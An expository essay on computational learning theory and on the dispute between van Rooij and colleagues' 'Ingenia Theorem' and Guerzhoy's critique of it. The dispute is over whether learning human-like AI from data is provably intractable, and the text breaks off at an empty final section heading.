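# Is human intelligence easier to learn than an arbitrary function?

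## What it means for a function to be hard to learn

Machine learning is a way of obtaining a program from examples instead of writing it by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect messages that people have already sorted, and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that correctly sorts both those messages and new ones. The method works well for some rules and badly for others, and computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science that took shape in the 1980s, tries to determine which rules can be learned this way. Researchers in the field have proved that for certain very broad classes of rules, no efficient algorithm learns every member from examples.

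Researchers disagree about whether those theorems apply to human intelligence. A person's behaviour can also be treated as a kind of rule, from situations to responses, with records of what people do as the examples. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that no method could do it in a feasible amount of time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objected that the proof concerns an arbitrary function, one about which the learner may assume almost nothing, whereas human behaviour is a particular and highly structured case. Much of the disagreement is about what "hard to learn" means. Its technical sense differs from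 the everyday one in several ways, the oddest being that no single function ever counts as hard.

### What counts as learning

Suppose a clinic asks each patient thirty yes/no questions and then decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The *target function* is the rule that the learner (always an algorithm here) tries to reproduce. In this case, the rule maps the thirty answers to a decision. An *example* is one patient's answers together with the correct decision. The *distribution* is how often each pattern of answers occurs, with some patterns common and others very rare. The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules the learner searches.

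Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) turned these ingredients into a definition, whose modern form is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. An algorithm learns a class if it meets two conditions for every target in the class and every distribution over the inputs. First, given independent random examples from that distribution, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by the same distribution. Second, its running time must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of input variables, the size of the target's description, 1/ε and 1/δ.

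Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain why there are two parameters. A random sample always has some chance of being useless (the same patient profile over and over, say), so the learner is allowed to fail outright with probability δ. Even a good sample is finite and misses fine detail, so the learner is also allowed to be wrong on a fraction ε of cases. Valiant's own version used a single number, h, and set both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to 1/h, though he remarked that two numbers would be more precise. His version also gave the learner only positive examples, sometimes along with an "oracle" that answers questions about inputs the learner chooses.

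The definition allows a learner to do badly on patterns that almost never occur, because the learner is tested on the same distribution that supplies its examples. But it requires a single algorithm to work for every target in the class and every distribution.

Real data rarely follow a rule in the chosen class exactly. For example, two patients with identical answers may need different decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore also give an "agnostic" definition, in which the distribution is over pairs of inputs and outputs, and the learner's error has to be within ε of the error of the best rule in its class, even if that rule is inaccurate.

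### Three questions that come apart

A function can be hard in three ways: a computer may need a long time to evaluate it, it may take many examples to determine it, or it may take a long time to find given those examples. The same function can be easy in one of these ways and very hard in another.

The number of examples, or *sample complexity*, depends for a finite class on how many candidates there are. Suppose a class H has |H| members and includes the target. Take a bad candidate, one with error above ε. It agrees with a random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). So the chance that any bad candidate at all survives m examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state for every finite class:

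m = ln(|H| / δ) / ε, rounded up.

What matters is the logarithm. Squaring the number of candidates no more than doubles the number of examples.

Suppose the clinic's rule is a *conjunction*, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "refer if the patient has a fever, is over sixty and does not smoke". Each of the thirty questions appears in the list as a required yes, as a required no, or not at all, so there are 3^30 such rules, about 206 trillion. With ε and δ both at 1%, the bound comes to 3,757 examples. A learner can find a rule that fits them without trying all 206 trillion, which would be slow. It starts with all sixty possible conditions and, for each patient the clinic referred, crosses off every condition that the patient fails to meet. This never removes a condition that belongs to the true rule, so the remaining rule fits all the examples and can err only by being too strict.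 The procedure takes about 225,000 elementary checks, so conjunctions are easy on all three counts.

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can compute the result instantly. If the function to be learned is one bit of the scrambled output and the key has 128 bits, there are at most 2^128 candidate functions. By the same bound, a modest data set of 9,333 examples is enough. But finding the key by brute force means searching about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, which would take some ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second. A cipher is good if nobody has a substantially better way to find the key. Valiant argued in 1984 that if a cipher resists an attacker who can request the encryption of messages of his own choosing, then no efficient algorithm can learn even an approximation to the encrypting function, which means the class of such functions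 is not learnable. He called this evidence circumstantial because it rests on the conjecture that good ciphers exist.

So a function can be quick to compute, and a few thousand examples can be enough to determine it, yet finding it can still take an infeasible amount of computation. The amount of computation needed to find it is called the *computational complexity of learning*, and the claim by van Rooij and colleagues is about this quantity.

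### When every function is equally likely

Some classes of functions are hard to learn simply because they require too many examples. Suppose the clinic's rule can be any function of the thirty answers. The answers can form 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, different patterns. The rule can assign yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^30) possible functions, a number about 323 million digits long.

Assume that all these functions are equally likely and all patterns equally common, and let the learner see a fraction f of the patterns with their correct answers. On those it can simply repeat what it saw. On any pattern outside them, exactly half of the functions that fit everything so far give yes, and the other half give no. Whatever the learner outputs there is wrong half the time, and its expected error over all patterns is

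(1 − f) / 2.

After seeing half of all patterns, the learner still has an error of 25%. To reach 1%, it has to see 98% of them, or about 1.05 billion. If the examples arrive at random, with repeats, it needs roughly 4.2 billion. More computing power doesn't help, because the examples contain no information about the remaining cases. Shalev-Shwartz (2015) states the general result in lecture slides. If the hypothesis class contains all functions, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

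Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal tastes good from three yes/no features (temperature, colour and smell). There are eight kinds of bowl, and so 256 possible rules for which kinds taste good. After a learner has seen six of the eight kinds, four rules still fit what it has seen. Whatever it predicts for the last two kinds, it gets both right under one of these rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth, so every learner gets the same set of scores across the four rules.

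Wolpert (1996) proved the *no-free-lunch theorem* in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely stated, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many targets on which the first has the lower expected error outside its training examples as there are targets on which the second does. For example, cross-validation is the standard practice of trying several methods on held-back data and keeping the best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst, yet the two perform equally well over all targets. The result requires scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong. With other scores, such as squared error, Wolpert found that some distinctions between algorithms remain.

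Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's conclusion depends almost entirely on weighting all functions equally, an assumption they say he never justified. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, past examples carry no information about them, so learning fails. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add the empirical point that real data sets compress well, while labels drawn uniformly at random almost never do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that does not need equal weighting: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

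That weaker statement is enough to show that every successful learner has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions to others that fit the same examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a number in the same range. Suppose we observe that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would say that 0 goes to 0. But 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among all nineteen possible answers for 0, so the observations alone don't favour any answer. One of these functions is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and it sends 0 to 9.

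Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't tell us which functions to expect, because learning from past problems what the next one will be like is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. In their toy model of evolution, if the first creatures compute functions picked uniformly from all possible ones, those that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, likewise argues that all learning proceeds from an initial guess. Learning has to start with some bias, and one well-known candidate is a preference for functions with short descriptions.

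A bias helps only when it suits the target. The learner that considers only conjunctions needs 3,757 examples where the unrestricted one needs a billion, but it will do badly if the clinic refers patients who have an odd number of symptoms. Wolpert later expressed this dependence as a formula in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where a learner's performance is an inner product of two lists, each with one entry for every possible target. One list describes the learner, the other describes how probable each target is, and performance is good when the large entries line up. Guerzhoy's example of a good match is the convolutional neural network, whose design is thought to suit natural images.

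### P, NP and the tools for proving hardness

No-free-lunch arguments are about missing information. We need computational complexity theory to show that a search takes too long even when all the information is available.

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size n of its input, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2^n is about 10^30. They study the growth rate because, as *Understanding Machine Learning* points out, the time in seconds depends on the machine. *P* is the class of yes/no problems that have an efficient algorithm. One such problem is whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match. An efficient algorithm colours any point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on through the network until every point is coloured or two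 linked points match.

*NP* is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that one can check efficiently. With three colours instead of two, anybody can check a proposed colouring quickly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one or to rule one out. Three-colouring is also *NP-complete*, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. Valiant wondered whether P = NP would make all interesting classes learnable. It would do so for rules that small programs compute quickly, because it is easy to check whether a small program fits the examples. Proofs that such rules are hard to learn therefore have to rely on an unproved assumption.

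The assumption is usually about *randomised* algorithms, which can make random choices. The class *RP* contains the problems for which an efficient randomised algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and, when the true answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. Running the algorithm twenty times brings the chance of missing a "yes" below one in a million, which is reliable enough for practical purposes. Because a learner gets its examples at random, "RP is not equal to NP" is a more natural assumption for hardness of learning than "P is not equal to NP". It is slightly stronger, but most researchers believe it too.

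A *reduction* shows that a new problem is hard by showing that an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve an old problem already believed to be hard. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *The computational complexity of learning*, cite a classic case. Suppose the clinic's rule consists of three conjunctions and refers a patient if at least one of them holds. Few examples are enough here too, about 10,350 by the formula above. Yet unless RP = NP, no efficient learner can always find a rule of this form. The reduction starts from three-colouring and turns a network into examples with one yes/no input per point. Each point gives a positive example in which every input is "yes" except its own. Each link gives a negative example in which every input is "yes" except those of the two linked points. If the network has a three-colouring, a rule with three conjunctions fits all the examples: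 for each colour, one conjunction requires "yes" at every point of the other colours. Conversely, any rule that fits gives a three-colouring if we colour each point according to a conjunction that its positive example satisfies. Two linked points cannot share a colour, because their common conjunction would then also accept the link's negative example. If we draw from these examples at random and set ε so low that a single mistake exceeds it, an efficient learner for such rules gives an efficient randomised algorithm for three-colouring.

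The reduction in this case proves only that the class is hard to learn when the answer must take a particular form. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz show that the class is efficiently learnable if the learner may express its answer in another form. One can multiply out the three conjunctions into a long list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", and treat every such triple as a new input. The number of examples needed rises from the order of d/ε to the order of d³/ε, where d is the number of original questions, but the search becomes easy. Cipher-based arguments do not have this limitation, because they rule out every efficiently usable form of answer.

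Finally, nearly all these theorems are *worst-case results*, which means they concern the hardest members of a class and don't settle whether the others are hard. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. SAT is NP-complete, but formulas in which every clause has only two parts belong to a special case, 2-SAT, which has an efficient algorithm. A particular formula is therefore not necessarily hard just because SAT is. In learning, a worst-case result says that for every efficient learner, the class contains a target on which it fails, and this target may differ from one learner to another.

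### Why no single function is hard

That last statement becomes false if its order is reversed to say that there is one target on which every efficient learner fails. For any function f that a program can compute efficiently, there is a learner that ignores its examples and outputs the program for f. This learner needs no data, makes no errors, and takes almost no time. Even the cipher is learnable in this sense once its key is fixed, because a learner with that key written into it succeeds. Learning is hard only when one learner has to deal with many possible targets and has no advance information about which one it will get.

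Even a large set of targets is not enough to define hardness if its size is fixed. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz observe that once the number of inputs, the class and the accuracy are all constants, exhaustive search takes constant time, which is trivially polynomial. For thirty inputs, the complete table of answers for any function fits in 128 megabytes. They therefore define efficient learning for a *sequence* of problems of growing size n, and require a single polynomial to bound the running time along the whole sequence. A hardness theorem shows that no such polynomial exists. It leaves open how long learning takes at n = 30 or any other given size. Similarly, confidence in a 128-bit cipher comes from decades of failed attacks on ciphers of about that size, and the asymptotic theory supplies only the general picture.

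The learner with the answer built in is, for practical purposes, a cheat, because somebody would have to know f already to write it. Ebtekar and colleagues distinguish predictors that exist as mathematical objects from predictors that are *accessible* to us. A predictor that contains next year's sporting results exists, but no one can get hold of it. So the existence of this learner doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, but it does mean that a theorem of this kind cannot be about human behaviour alone. To apply one, we have to place human behaviour in a growing family of possible targets and give a reason to think that it is as hard to learn as the family's hardest members.

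## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Van Rooij and colleagues propose such a family. They define a learning problem, *AI-by-Learning*, whose target is what people do in all sorts of increasingly complex situations. They argue that no method can solve it in time polynomial in that complexity, a result they call the *Ingenia Theorem*.

Van Rooij and colleagues are arguing against companies and researchers who claim that machine learning will inevitably, and soon, produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can take on arbitrary new problems as people do. A person can, for example, play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel. For the sake of argument, van Rooij and colleagues accept *computationalism*, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, and so accept that a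 program could in principle do all this. They dispute that this makes such a program feasible in practice, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

### An engineer with every advantage

The argument starts with a thought experiment about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Each of her data points pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can draw these pairs from the true distribution of human behaviour, without measurement errors, sampling bias or irrelevant detail. Real engineers have much worse data, mostly scraped from the internet. The context is often missing, and they don't know exactly which situation led to which behaviour, or where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins.

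Ingenia can also freely use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Human cognition is assumed to be a computation, so she knows that at least one suitable program exists, namely whatever program generates the human behaviour in her data.

Van Rooij and colleagues then set the standard for success very low. Ingenia's method is allowed to fail on almost every attempt, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly as the situations become more complex. A successful attempt only has to produce a program that acts human-like slightly more often than one that picks its behaviour at random.

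These generous assumptions are meant to establish a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. If the task is infeasible even for Ingenia, the paper argues, it must be infeasible for engineers who have worse data and more ambitious goals.

### The formal problem

The proof represents each situation s in Ingenia's task as a string of n bits, so n measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. It represents each behaviour b as a string of m bits, and B is the set of all m-bit strings. The situation-behaviour distribution D determines how often each pair (s, b) turns up when Ingenia draws a sample, and D_n is the same distribution for situations of length n.

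For each situation s, the set B_s contains the behaviours that people may display in it. Suppose a stranger on a train drops a glove. With m = 10 there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and perhaps four of them are human-like: picking the glove up, calling out, pointing at it, and looking away. A program that chooses at random then behaves in a human-like way with probability |B_s| / |B| = 4/1,024, or about 0.4%. The proof assumes for simplicity that B_s has the same size in every situation, so this probability is also the same in every situation.

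The learner's output is a program, L_A, for some algorithm A. The number K is the maximum length of that program, which one can think of as the memory that Ingenia has for storing it. AI-by-Learning is then the following problem. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random samples,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n), where s comes from D_n.

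The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation. A has to beat chance by a margin of ε(n), and δ(n) is how often the learning method has to produce such an A. These letters have nearly the opposite meaning in PAC learning, where δ is the permitted chance of failure and ε is the permitted error.

Both δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be *non-negligible*, meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d once n is large enough. The function 1/n³ qualifies, although it is only one in a million at n = 100. The function 1/2^n shrinks too fast to qualify, and is about 8 × 10^(−31) at n = 100. In the glove example, if ε(n) is 0.01, a program passes by acting human-like 1.4% of the time.

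The proof places two conditions on the programming language. The language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines, which is meant to exclude algorithms too simple to have any chance of resembling human cognition. According to the paper, it would be fair to demand a language that can express every computable function, but the proof doesn't need that. The proof also allows every program in the language to run in polynomial time. The claimed difficulty is therefore in finding A, and it remains even if A is fast and all human thinking consists of efficient computations.

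### Perfect-vs-Chance

Van Rooij and colleagues prove their theorem by a reduction from a problem they call *Perfect-vs-Chance*, and they admit that it is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human cognition. Its input is a number k and a source of random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The source is guaranteed to be of one of two kinds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
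- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)).

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. The paper writes it as δ, but it is unrelated to δ(n). With n = 100 and c = 0.1, the excess over one half is about 10^(−19), so "chance" means almost exactly one half. The problem is to determine which kind of source one has.

The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, even though they are so different, because failing to find a good short program after a long search doesn't show that there isn't one. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling them apart is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so an efficient method for doing it would make RP equal to NP. Both the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance and the Ingenia Theorem rest on the assumption that RP and NP differ.

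Hirahara's theorem was a substantial result in its own right. Some thirty years earlier, the complexity theorist Ker-I Ko had asked how hard it is to learn efficient programs. Ko also showed that no "relativizing" proof could establish NP-hardness. A relativizing proof is one that would still work if all programs could consult an arbitrary extra source of answers. Most proofs in complexity theory are of this type, so Hirahara needed a different technique.

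The proof starts from a problem about switches. The problem uses formulas built from "and" and "or" without "not", such as "(1 or 2) and (1 or 3)", where each number means that switch is on. Turning on every switch always satisfies the formula, but fewer may be enough. In this example, switch 1 is enough by itself, but if it is off, switches 2 and 3 must both be on. Finding the fewest switches that satisfy a formula is difficult, and for large formulas even approximating that number roughly is NP-hard.

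Hirahara turns such a formula into a source of pairs using *secret sharing*, a way of splitting a secret among several parties so that only certain groups can recover it. Each switch first gets a long random key, which stays the same for all the pairs. To produce a pair, the source picks a random bit y and splits it into shares, one for each switch. In the example, it can pick two random bits whose sum (modulo 2) is y, and give both to switch 1, the first to switch 2 and the second to switch 3. The shares of any group of switches that satisfies the formula then determine y, and the shares of any other group reveal nothing about it. The source encrypts each share with its switch's key and puts the encrypted shares into x.

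A program that contains the keys of a satisfying group can decrypt their shares and output y every time. If each key has 1,000 bits, a program needs about 1,000 bits to store key 1, or about 2,000 to store keys 2 and 3. A program too short to contain the keys of any satisfying group can do almost no better than guess, even with unlimited time, because random keys can't be compressed and a single x doesn't reveal them. So whether a short program can predict y depends on whether a small number of switches can satisfy the formula, which is NP-hard to determine.

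### What the limit on program size does

The argument depends on the limit k. Even a source of the "chance" kind has a longer program that predicts y perfectly, since a program with all the keys can always recover the secret. Such a program is also easy to find. Hirahara's encryption is linear, so y is always the sum, modulo 2, of some fixed selection of the bits of x. Each example therefore gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the selection. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, finds a selection that fits, and writing it down takes about n bits, one for each bit of x. But it is NP-hard to decide whether some much shorter program would do the same.

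Learning remains hard if the learner may exceed the limit a little. Hirahara proved that in the "chance" case programs fail even if they are longer than k by a factor that grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as √n or n^0.01. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since brought the corresponding factor close to its theoretical maximum for a version of the switch problem with many formulas at once. But Gaussian elimination solves the instances Hirahara constructed once the learner may output a program of about n bits.

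This doesn't mean that learning is easy in general when programs can be of any length. Cipher-based arguments like Valiant's cover that case, but they need the stronger assumption that good ciphers exist. According to Hirahara, it is an outstanding open question whether one can prove that learning is NP-hard when the learner may output any program of polynomial size. Hirahara also cites a result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that one common type of reduction can't prove this unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

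The number K in AI-by-Learning has the same role as k. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that Ingenia can always buy more memory and work with a larger limit K′. They also point out that engineers who expect machine learning to reach AGI implicitly assume that their approach keeps working as the limit grows. The Ingenia Theorem applies again at the new limit, though the distribution on which her method fails may be different. The theorem does not cover an engineer who must match a program of length K but may use n times as much space.

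### The reduction

The proof of the Ingenia Theorem is by contradiction. It assumes that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, then uses M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara's theorem rules out if RP and NP differ.

The proof first treats the Perfect-vs-Chance source as a source of human behaviour. Each x counts as a situation and each y as the behaviour in it, and K is set equal to k. There are now only two possible behaviours and one is right, so the chance level is 1/2. This substitution requires M to work on any source it is given. Guerzhoy, who disputes that human behaviour can stand in for an arbitrary source, quotes the paper's appendix as requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution".

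The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run M on samples from the source to get a program A.
2. Draw fresh samples and count how often A predicts y correctly.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best score is clearly above one half, and "chance" otherwise.

If the source is of the "perfect" kind, a suitable program exists, so each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats chance by ε(n). With enough runs, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If the source is of the "chance" kind, every program within the length limit is practically at chance on it, so whatever M outputs can look good only through luck in the testing. The samples in step 2 have to be fresh because a program might fit the samples that M used but do poorly on new ones.

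For example, if δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n and n is 100, each run has at least a 1% chance of success, and a successful program is right at least 51% of the time. The probability that r runs all fail is at most 0.99^r. This falls below 1% at r = 459, so 459 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success.

The testing has to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. We can put the dividing line at 50.5%, so that a score misleads us only if it is off by at least half a percentage point. The lecture notes *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2023) include the inequality we need, which is due to Chernoff. The score on t fresh samples exceeds the true success rate by more than a given amount g with probability at most e^(−2tg²), and the same bound holds for falling short of it. For all 459 scores to be accurate to within g = 0.005 with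 a probability of 99%, it is enough that

459 × 2 × e^(−2t × 0.005²) ≤ 0.01,

which gives t = ln(91,800) / 0.00005, or about 229,000 fresh samples per run. The whole procedure uses about 105 million test samples. It answers correctly with a probability of at least 98%, since the runs may all fail (1%) or a score may mislead (1%).

The proof depends only on how fast the number of samples grows, even though a hundred million is a lot for deciding between two options. Doubling n to 200 gives 919 runs with about 970,000 fresh samples each, or eight to nine times as many samples in total. Each further doubling multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, as it does for any polynomial. So if M runs in polynomial time, the whole procedure does too, and it solves Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, no such M can exist.

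This argument doesn't depend on how M works. M could be a neural network trained by today's methods or something nobody has thought of yet, which is why the proof is claimed to cover every present and future form of machine learning.

### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues think the theorem gives a reliable lower bound on how hard it is to build human-like AI from human data. They think real engineers face a harder version of the problem than Ingenia, who had perfect data, free choice of method, a guarantee that a solution exists and a very low standard to meet. They also extend the conclusion to human-level systems, which perform tasks as well as people do, although success in the formal problem depends only on whether behaviour is human-like.

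They accept that the problem may be solvable in practice when situations are trivially simple. But they argue that performance can't scale up, because the time and number of samples needed become astronomical as n approaches the complexity of real life. As with the cipher, the shortage is of time rather than samples. If some program of length at most K is perfect, then by the bound for finite classes, about 70 examples per bit of K are enough for an error of 1%.

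The authors also conclude that the claim that AGI is inevitable contradicts itself. They argue that building a human-like AI amounts to searching for one object in a large space of possibilities. Anybody who says this search is bound to succeed in practice must have a method that provably finds the object in a realistic amount of time, and the theorem implies that there is no such method. They call it "astronomically unlikely" that any system built in the next few decades or so will be anything like a human mind.

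This seems to conflict with everyday experience with AI systems, which often appear very human-like. The authors reply that engineers made these systems with efficient methods, or with slow ones that they stopped early, so the systems can't have solved an intractable problem. They argue that the systems, which they call "decoys", must therefore deviate from human behaviour in a great many situations and, however much they improve, will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". The authors predict that a system that looks human-like in casual tests will behave quite differently under rigorous ones. They believe that published tests, which are evidence separate from the proof, already show this pattern.

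Van Rooij and colleagues give two reasons why it would not help engineers to build one capacity at a time, such as language first, then reasoning, then perception. First, a capacity such as language is already general. People can use it in an unlimited range of situations, so van Rooij and colleagues think the theorem applies to it directly. Second, they argue that even if engineers could efficiently learn each smaller part by itself, they could not efficiently combine the parts, because that would give them an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem excludes.

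Van Rooij and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists and computer scientists, devote much of their paper to what this means for the study of the mind. They introduce the word *makeism* for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it (some makeists think it is also necessary). If nobody can feasibly build one, they argue, researchers who treat an AI system as a model of human thinking are studying a decoy and will get a distorted picture of people. They want psychologists to keep the mathematics of computation but use it differently. For example, psychologists could check whether a theory of some mental ability requires the brain to solve an intractable problem, and revise the theory if it does.

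## Whether human behaviour can be treated as an arbitrary distribution

The Ingenia Theorem is about every source of data of a certain kind, while the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw from it is about a single source, human behaviour. Getting from one to the other takes an extra step. To state that step we need the notion of a *polynomial-time samplable distribution* (*samplable* for short), which is a source of data that some efficient program with access to random bits could generate. The argument then goes as follows:

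1. Human behaviour in the situations people meet follows a distribution D, and D is samplable.
2. Anyone who builds a human-like AI from human data has solved AI-by-Learning for D, because AI-by-Learning sets a lower standard.
3. Unless RP = NP, no efficient method solves AI-by-Learning for every samplable distribution.
4. If no efficient method solves it for every samplable distribution, then no efficient method solves it for D.
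5. Therefore, unless RP = NP, no efficient method builds a human-like AI from human data.

Premise 1 follows from computationalism if we add that human thinking, and the world that presents people with situations, don't take an unreasonable amount of computation. Premise 3 is the theorem itself. The argument depends most on premise 4, which isn't true by logic alone. Even if no method can learn every samplable distribution, some method may still learn a particular one. Defending premise 4 therefore requires showing that D in particular is as hard to learn as the hardest samplable distributions.

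### The two meanings of D

Guerzhoy argues that the original paper skips this step by using the letter D for two things. D is the distribution of what people do in the informal description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but any samplable distribution in the proof. He released his objection as a preprint in 2024, and it was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper.

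The difference matters when the proof gives the assumed learning method M samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance source, which may consist of encrypted shares and hidden bits. If M learns human behaviour well but is useless on encrypted shares, it doesn't help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and no contradiction follows. The proof therefore doesn't rule out such a method.

We can close the gap by requiring M to work on every samplable distribution. Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work under this definition. But the problem is then to learn an arbitrary efficiently computable function from examples, and "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for it. He adds that the difficulty of that problem has been well known, at least in outline, since Valiant's 1984 paper. Guerzhoy's later survey of arguments against language models, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), describes the proof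 as showing that some samplable functions are unlearnable, which is a different claim from saying that human-level language is one of them.

### Photographs and bright pictures

To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to other tasks. In one, the "situations" are photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images labelled by what they show, and the "behaviours" are the correct labels. The proof assumes nothing about D except that it is samplable, so every step still applies. It would then follow that no efficient method can learn to label ImageNet photographs, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012.

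Guerzhoy sees three possible explanations. The formal definition may fail to capture what "intractable" means for a task, the proof may be flawed, or researchers may have solved ImageNet even though it is intractable. He concedes that the last is a remote possibility. A defender of the theorem might even welcome this last explanation and say that image classifiers are decoys that would fail under stricter tests.

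He therefore gives a second task, to which this reply does not apply. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and the task is to tell dark pictures, whose average is below 128, from bright ones. A simple learner can find the lowest average among the bright pictures in its training data and classify a new picture as bright if its average is at least that high. It errs only on bright pictures that are dimmer than every bright one it has seen. If these made up more than 1% of all pictures, a random sample of 459 pictures would have missed them all with a probability of less than 0.99^459, which is just under 1%. So 459 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, whatever the pictures show. Yet the argument from premises 1 to 4 implies that this task is intractable too.

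The theorem implies that every efficient learner fails on some source of labelled pictures. For example, we could take one of the sources Hirahara constructed and display its encrypted shares as black and white pixels. Each picture would look like static, and its label would be the hidden bit. This doesn't make it hard to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, for every efficient learner, we can describe a population whose behaviour it couldn't learn, such as people who look at static and always call out the hidden bit, but no actual population behaves like this.

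Guerzhoy compares premise 4 to the claim that a particular logical formula must be hard to solve because SAT is NP-complete. 2-SAT formulas are easy because each clause has only two parts. If we make A false in the clause "A or B", B has to be true. That may force the values of other variables, and we can follow this chain until it ends or reaches a contradiction. In a clause with three parts, making A false still leaves a choice between the other two, and such choices multiply. In the same way, D may have a structure that makes it easy to learn.

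Guerzhoy mentions some of the structure in D. If the situations are natural images, they are organised hierarchically, and if the behaviours are chess moves, they mostly obey the rules of chess. We can therefore rule out many samplable distributions before seeing any data. The remaining ones may still be hard to learn, but the theorem doesn't show that they are, because its proof isn't restricted to them.

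### Why the theorem is not a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Dr. Ingenia has so many advantages. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder by asking her to cope with arbitrary distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues didn't prove that learning from an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from human data. Similarly, we could prove that no locksmith, even with perfect light and the best tools, can quickly open every lock a factory could make. That wouldn't establish the least time a locksmith needs to open one particular door.

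The mismatch is especially clear because the formal problem only requires a program to do slightly better than chance. Some behaviours are appropriate in many situations and others in almost none. Averaged over all the behaviours in B, the share of situations in which a behaviour is appropriate is exactly the chance level, |B_s| / |B|. So unless all behaviours are appropriate equally often, a program can beat chance by repeating a single behaviour in every situation.

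In the example of the dropped glove, the chance level was about 0.4%. Suppose people look on in silence in 5% of all situations. A program that always looks on in silence is then human-like at least 5% of the time, or about thirteen times as often as chance. A learner can find this program by picking the most common behaviour in a few thousand samples. As long as the 5% doesn't shrink towards the chance level when situations get longer, this crude method solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. It fails on the sources in Hirahara's proof because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 there.

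Nobody would call the silent program human-like, but it meets the theorem's low standard, which van Rooij and colleagues claim all existing AI systems fail to meet. If D means human behaviour, the formal problem is too easy for us to learn much from it about building a mind. A higher standard would exclude the silent program, but somebody would then have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn to that standard.

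### Samplable and open-ended

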